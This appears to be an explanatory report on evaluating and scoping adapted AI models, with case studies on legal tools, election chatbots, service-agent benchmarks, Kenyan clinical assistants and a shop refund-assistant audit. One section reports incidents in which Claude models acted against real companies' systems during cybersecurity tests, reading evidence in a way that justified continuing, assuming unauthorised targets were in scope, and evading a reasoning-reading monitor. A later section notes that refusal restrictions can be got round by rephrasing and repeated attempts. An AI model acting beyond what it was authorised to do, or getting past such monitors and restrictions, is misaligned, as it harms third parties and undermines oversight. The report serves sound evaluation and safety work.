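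Practical Law stated that the "undue burden" test applies in abortion cases, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model may have relied on the rule it learned in pretraining rather than on the articles, much as models with low definition adherence keep to a familiar label. Or the product may have given the model only excerpts that didn't mention the change. Users can't check this, because they can see which documents the product found but not which passages it passed to the model.

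These rates are for the products as they were in spring 2024, and LexisNexis had already released a new version by the time the paper came out. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates may overstate how often lawyers saw errors in everyday work.

### Chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so a model's memory of them is unreliable. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The test used questions that Google suggests when people begin to type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the interim results from 151,872 answers.

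In an October sample of answers from seven products about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. The other four averaged about 7%, if all seven products gave the same number of answers. Across all seven, 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

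An outdated answer may mean that the product didn't search, that it found an old page, or that it found the right page and misread it. The error rates can't distinguish these causes. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) reports observations by campaign practitioners who monitored chatbots during the state's primary. When the models searched the web, their answers included breaking news within hours. When they relied on training data, some discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run but missed his current run for governor. This wasn't a controlled test, but it suggests that failing to search was a common cause of outdated answers.

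Products can also send people to a poor source even when they search. States United, a group that works on election integrity, reviewed nearly 1,000 answers that ChatGPT and Google AI gave in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

In the October test, the products refused, failed or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, but for only 14% of the same questions in English. The voting rules were identical, so the language of the question must have affected how the products searched or responded.

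None of this shows how many voters got wrong information, since that also depends on what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. The analysis counted conversations by topic, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

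### Service agents with a company policy

The evidence closest to the shop's situation comes from simulations. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent (a model that can use tools) receives a written company policy and access to a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

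According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each designed so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. A successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer must do some of the steps. The order of the steps therefore matters more, as it would if the shop's customer had to photograph a broken lamp before the assistant could approve a refund.

The benchmark also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all of k attempts. It is stricter than pass@k, which needs only one success. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every task, then

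pass^k = p^k

Here are two imaginary agents that look equally good on a single attempt:

| | One attempt | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always right on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent can apply every part of the policy but does so unreliably, so two customers with the same case may get different decisions. The second agent has gaps that the shop could find and work around, for instance by sending split-parcel orders to staff.

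*τ-bench* describes the agents of 2024 as fragile when customers varied their behaviour or gave incomplete information. Researchers still use its measure of reliability over repeated attempts, and *Rollout-Time Intervention* (October 2026) reports it for up to four attempts. A shop may see the same case far more often. An agent that gets a case right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake across a hundred customers with that case.

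*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that an agent succeeds on a τ²-bench task only if both the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer are correct. Some tasks require the agent to refuse, and others require it to act correctly. An agent that refused everybody could pass many of the refusal tasks, so a shop should look at the scores for the two kinds of task separately.

Because the test supplies the policy, most failures probably come from misreading or misapplying it, misusing the tools, or failing to get the facts from the customer. The final result doesn't show which of these happened, and it can be correct even when the agent made a mistake. For example, an agent that issues a refund without checking the delivery date may still leave the database in the correct state if the customer was entitled to it.

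Scores on these tests don't measure the error rate with real customers, who are less predictable than a language model with a script. Developers also train agents for this kind of work. The agents in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, for example, were trained on a separate dataset before the test. A shop could measure its own error rate by having staff check a random sample of real conversations against the handbook.

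### Clinical assistants in Kenya

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They have a three-year diploma and often can't consult a senior doctor. Several clinics have tried AI assistants that read an officer's notes on real patients and comment on the diagnosis and treatment.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviews one such assistant, which 16 clinics used between July and September 2024. Doctors examined 1,469 records. The assistant's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 (99%), but 115 (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation.

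Only 14 records departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful recommendations were in records that agreed with them. Advice can evidently follow the guidelines in general and still be wrong for the patient. Misreading may explain some of these cases. The assistant made something up in 3.4% of the records, most often by misinterpreting an abbreviation or a drug's name. If it reads an abbreviation as the wrong condition, it can correctly apply a guideline for an illness the patient doesn't have.

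Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. But in 118 records, the assistant fully removed a risk that had been in the officer's first notes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant's prompt set out its role and limits, to keep its advice in line with Kenya's national treatment guidelines. The trial assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi, to work with or without the assistant. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 participating patients.

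Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, and its results make a reduction that large unlikely.

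The assistant did improve the officers' notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. Doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which it raised a red alert, its most serious warning. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The doctors thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

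The trial therefore measured the assistant together with the people who used it. If officers often follow good advice only in part, patients may do no better than they would with mediocre advice. A clinic needs to know this combined effect before buying the product, but it is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

It is also unclear how much the guidelines contributed. Agweyu and colleagues compared officers with and without the assistant, but did not compare the assistant with and without its instructions about the guidelines. GPT-4o learned a great deal of medicine in pretraining, and much of the advice in national guidelines is the same across countries, so only cases in which the Kenyan guidelines differ from the usual advice could show whether the model was following them.

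### When the prompt is wrong

The prompt in the shop example correctly goes against the model's habit, but prompts can also be wrong, as they were in a set of incidents from 2026. These happened in cybersecurity tests, not in ordinary use. The prompts told Claude models that they were working in a simulation and had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet, and they acted against real companies' systems.

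Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. At the time, Anthropic thought the models acted as they did because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation, added a fourth case and published a closer analysis.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. When the researchers showed other copies of the model the same signs one at a time, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence but gave it less weight when it came after the false statement and the model's own earlier reasoning.

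The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may not have been the main reason for its actions, though. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief had been the main reason, weakening it should have changed the model's behaviour more. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing with the task, and that the company should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its writing.

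Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised targeting the company, the model went ahead much less often. More evidence that the company was real would not have helped, because the model was wrong about which systems the task covered.

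Anthropic hadn't predicted behaviour this serious from its tests before release. The company found the fourth case in August, in records that its first search had missed, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as severe. Large collections of records can therefore reveal failures too rare or unusual for planned tests to catch. But monitoring software can miss them too. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning.

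A shop can also test its assistant by giving it the evidence by itself. Suppose the shop's prompt wrongly states that every order arrives within two days, but the courier's record shows that a lamp ordered on 1 March took ten. If the assistant gives the delivery date as 11 March when given only the record, but as 3 March in the full conversation, it can read the record. The owner should then correct the prompt before paying for a better model.

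## Using the evidence to decide what a model may be used for

Once the shop has corrected its prompt, it still has to decide which requests the assistant may handle. The assistant's scope of use is the set of tasks, inputs and conditions for which somebody has judged it fit. "Refunds" is too vague a scope to test. "Refund requests in English for single-parcel orders with a recorded delivery date, with staff checking every refusal" is much better, because the shop can collect test cases that fit the description and send all other requests to a person.

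### Intended purpose, context of use and mapping

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds an assistant on a rented model may therefore count as a provider. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so what the provider writes helps set the standard for its own product. Because a stated purpose is only an intention, a scope of use also requires evidence that the system works.

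The Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. A shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, but using the same model to sort job applications would be. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that a company that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations.

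Most of those obligations don't apply yet. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to amendments to the rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). These moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026), but the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time. The amendments did not change the definition of intended purpose.

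That definition suits single-purpose products better than general-purpose models. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) notes that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms. The shop can learn from such exclusions which uses are prohibited, but not whether the model can handle refunds.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a narrower term in guidance on AI that produces evidence about drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines a "context of use" as the model's specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The description should include what other evidence people will use alongside the model's output. Two invented examples show why this matters:

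- A model predicts which participants in a drug trial are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction. They go home after their dose, and the model alone decides who they are. Its influence is high and so are the consequences of a mistake, so the FDA rates the risk as high.
- A model checks photographs of vials for the right amount of a drug. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. This makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

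By the same reasoning, the shop could reduce the risk of wrongful refusals without changing the model by having staff check refusals. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* (Henderson, 2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, treats defining scope as an organisation's task. One of its four functions, Map, involves establishing the context and characterising the risks, according to an unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026). NIST is revising the framework, and in a July 2025 plan the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which wouldn't affect Map much.

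The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, has also taken up the idea. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) covers customer service and has a section on "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use".

None of these definitions depends on what happens inside a model. The FDA may want to know a high-risk model's architecture and training data, but knowing how developers built a model is different from knowing what it relies on for a particular answer.

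### What each way of adapting a model is likely to supply

How the shop adapted its model gives some indication of where to look for failures. The table draws on the experiments in the earlier sections.

| Way of adapting the model | What it most plausibly supplies | Typical failure | Test that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | A pointer to something the model can already do | A habit or later text outweighs it | Use a case where the instruction and the habit disagree, and ask again late in a conversation |
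| Demonstrations | Evidence about which task to do and, in larger models, a new mapping | The examples fit several rules, or the model copies the most similar one | Use cases on which the possible rules disagree |
| Guideline | Rules the model can consult and combine | The model overlooks a clause or keeps to the usual meaning of a term | Change one definition and check that only the affected decisions change |
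| Fine-tuning by imitation | Dependable habits that match the training examples | A shortcut that works only on similar cases, or an old rule that persists | Break a pattern that all the training cases share |
| Fine-tuning by reward | More reliable use of steps the model sometimes got right | The model learns whatever earns the reward, such as a format | Score the content separately, on cases the reward program never checked |
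| Retrieval | Current facts and similar past cases | The search misses a passage or finds an expired one, or the model follows the majority of old cases | Supply the right passage by hand, then change the labels on the old cases |

These are failures to test for, and a given model may not have them. Much of the evidence comes from small models, and the strongest current models do better on at least some of these tests. Products also combine several methods, so the shop should test the complete assistant first and use the last column to trace any failures it finds.

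### Auditing the refund assistant

If the assistant has the handbook in its prompt, auditors could test it on five groups of cases, writing down the right answers before they run it.

| Group | Example | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cases | A customer returns a toaster a week after buying it | Refund |
| Handbook contradicts common practice | The lamp bought on 1 March and delivered on 11 March, with a request on 5 April and another on 12 April | Refund on 5 April, refuse on 12 April |
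| Reworded rules | The clause now gives customers "until the end of the thirtieth day after the goods reach them" | The same decisions as before |
| New combinations of rules | Parcels arrive on 11 and 20 March 2026, and the deadline falls on a Sunday | Monday 20 April |
| Cases the handbook doesn't cover | The courier left the lamp with a neighbour on 11 March, the neighbour handed it over on 20 March, and the customer asks on 15 April | Pass the request to staff |

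Each case in the second group should have a partner in which the customer asks after the handbook's deadline. The handbook counts from delivery, which comes after purchase, so whenever the two ways of counting disagree, the correct decision is to approve. Without these partners, an assistant that approved everything would be right every time.

For the reworded rules, the shop should count how many decisions change as well as how many are right, because new errors can offset corrections. The two nearly cancelled out when researchers reversed the order of a codebook. A few rewordings should also change the rule's meaning. For example, if the new clause counts from dispatch and the lamp left the warehouse on 8 March, the deadline is 7 April, so the assistant should refuse a request made on 9 April. An assistant that still counts from delivery would approve it.

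Eight clauses that can affect a deadline form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, so the shop can't collect many real examples of each combination. But it can write test cases for a random selection of combinations and keep those combinations out of the prompt's examples and any training data.

The neighbour case belongs in the last group because the answer depends on what counts as delivery. The customer is too late if the period starts on 11 March, but in time if it starts on 20 March. Two members of staff should read each case in this group. If they disagree about a case that the handbook was supposed to cover, the shop needs to fix the handbook before attributing errors to the model. An assistant that passed every request to staff would get a perfect score on this group, so the group's results count only alongside those from the other groups.

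### What 300 cases can show

If an assistant fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300 = 0.049 chance of handling 300 cases without a failure, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. If the shop sees no failures in 300 cases, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

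Here are imaginary results for an audit with 300 cases in each group:

| Group | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 1.0% |
| Handbook contradicts common practice | 3 | 2.6% |
| Reworded rules | 1 | 1.6% |
| New combinations | 24 | 11% |
| Not covered | 90 | 35% |

If the shop had divided 300 cases among the five groups, finding no failures in a group's 60 cases would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 5%. The full audit takes 1,500 cases. Checking them by hand would take 75 hours at three minutes each, but a program can calculate the right deadline for most cases in the first four groups.

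The limits hold only for cases like those sampled. Suppose the shop had taken 300 real requests at random, and the handbook and common practice disagreed in only six. An assistant that got 30% of such cases wrong would still have a 12% chance (0.7^6) of making no mistake on those six. If it handled all other requests correctly, its overall failure rate would be 0.6%, so "below 1%" would be true. But 30% of the customers whose lamps arrived late and who asked during the disputed period would get the wrong answer.

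The cases also have to be independent. If somebody writes ten stories and changes the names in each one 30 times, the shop has closer to ten cases than 300, and ten cases without a failure only put the failure rate below 26%. Asking about the same lamp 300 times shows only how consistent the assistant is about that lamp. And if the shop rewrites the prompt after a failure, it needs new cases, because it has adjusted the assistant to the old ones.

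Given the results above, the shop might let the assistant decide the first three kinds of case and send combinations to staff. In the last group, the assistant answered 90 of 300 requests that it should have passed on, so the shop can't rely on it to detect when a case is outside its scope. The shop can use conditions that an ordinary program can check in the order record, such as a single parcel, a delivery signed for by the customer and no sale goods. Any order that fails a condition goes to a person before the assistant makes a decision. Some unusual cases will still get through, which is one reason to keep reviewing a random sample of real conversations.

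### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies only to the particular model, prompt, set of documents and search program tested. A new model needs a full audit even if its developer presents it as an upgrade. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved fewer CL-bench tasks than GPT-5.1.

When the shop changes its policy, it needs new test cases to find out whether the assistant still applies the old rule. If the refund period drops to 14 days from delivery, the lamp's deadline becomes 25 March. A refund request on 28 March is a good test because the assistant should refuse it under the new policy, but both the old handbook and the usual 30 days from purchase would allow it.

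A new document store or search program can cause failures even if the model and policy stay the same. The shop should rerun the audit with the real search switched on and include questions whose answers differ between the current handbook and any older one in the document store.

The AI Act's related concept of "substantial modification" covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. This is a sensible trigger, but a system's performance can also get worse when the people using it haven't changed it. The FDA draft describes data drift, where inputs start to differ from the training data, as might happen if the shop began selling furniture that arrives in six parcels. A supplier might also update a rented model without much notice. If the failure rate had risen to 5%, checking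 60 new cases a week would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure each week.

### Narrowing a model to its job

Besides discussing refunds, a general model can give medical advice and write essays, which the shop may want to prevent. The shop can instruct the model to answer only questions about orders, or train it on examples of polite refusals. Either method can make unwanted answers rarer and keep most conversations within the scope of the audit.

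Studies suggest that a model's other abilities often remain after narrow training. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to put a thin wrapper over an old ability, and that a little retraining could bring the ability back. Instructions can also be fragile. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's tests, one ordinary sentence was enough to undo an instructed change of meaning. Narrow training can also harm abilities the shop wants to keep. In *Beyond Prediction*, the model that learned only to state rules could no longer sort items by them.

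It isn't surprising that suppressed abilities survive. Refusal training rewards the model for refusing the requests in the training data, and to do that it only has to learn to recognise such requests and respond differently. Removing the ability itself would take further changes to the weights, which the training doesn't reward. The permitted job also requires much of the same ability. A model that explains refunds in French uses much of the French it would need to write an essay.

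So a model that refuses a request may respond differently to the same request in another form. Sampling is less reassuring here than in the refund audit, because someone trying to get around a restriction doesn't choose requests at random and can keep trying. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, a person who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The shop therefore also needs limits outside the model. Its payment system can require that an order belong to the logged-in customer and can cap refund amounts. The assistant should have no access to other customers' records. A short ordinary program can calculate the deadline, so the assistant only has to establish the facts and explain the result. These limits work even if the model misunderstands its instructions. For example, an actual block on internet access would have kept the Claude models in Anthropic's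 cybersecurity tests out of real companies' systems.

### Judging a model as an employer judges staff

An employer might reasonably object that much of the research in the earlier sections is irrelevant to this decision. A shop hiring a clerk looks at references, arranges a trial week and checks the clerk's work, without investigating how the clerk's brain represents the task. If an AI assistant makes fewer mistakes than the staff, the shop has a good reason to use it, however it arrives at its answers.

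The FDA is considering a version of this approach for medical devices that use generative AI. DHInsights reports that the agency suggests tests for software "with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, which can receive almost any input and give many different responses. In August 2026, the FDA therefore proposed for discussion a competency assessment loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify.

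*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes how a clinical device could be approved and monitored. The device would first be given standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. Developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on past patients' records, letting it work in the background during real consultations, or having it talk to people who play patients. The required evidence would depend on how serious a mistake could be and how independently the device acts, from providing information to acting without supervision. After approval, doctors might review samples of its work, and the tests might be repeated at intervals.

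Lenz points out that the proposal doesn't explain how developers should set the standards a device has to meet, and that the FDA is still seeking advice on sample sizes. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. It drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

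There are good reasons to judge a model by its results. Evidence from inside a model can mislead, since a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Most companies can't examine the hidden states of the models they rent. And a customer who is owed a refund cares more about getting it than about how the model reached the decision.

The comparison with staff is limited because employers know from experience which human abilities go together, so they can learn a lot about a clerk from a short trial. A clerk who handles split parcels correctly can almost certainly state the refund period. The same inference is risky for a model, which may give a rule correctly but fail to apply it, or the reverse. This is a reason to test a model more broadly than a clerk, but not necessarily to examine its internals.

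An assistant's mistakes can also affect more customers than a clerk's. If one of ten clerks misreads a clause, perhaps a tenth of customers are affected, and a colleague may notice. An assistant that misreads the same clause can repeat the mistake in every conversation. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test, though clerks presumably do the same during a trial week.

Behaviour alone is enough to justify a use if these conditions hold:

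- The requests in use resemble those in the audit, and staff continue to check a random sample.
- The audit includes cases where the written rule, common practice and past examples lead to different answers.
- Somebody can recognise a wrong answer at a reasonable cost.
- The acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, but showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million.
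- A single mistake does limited damage that people can repair, and limits outside the model prevent many mistakes from adding up.
- The shop repeats the audit when the model, policy or documents change.

A refund assistant can meet all of these. The model that decides which trial participants go home would have more trouble meeting them, because one mistake could kill somebody and a trial may not have enough participants to measure a very low failure rate. Knowing how such a model reaches its predictions would be valuable, but current methods for examining hidden states have been tested mostly on simple tasks in small open models. For now, the sponsor would do better to reduce the model's influence, such as by having a doctor review each participant before sending them home.
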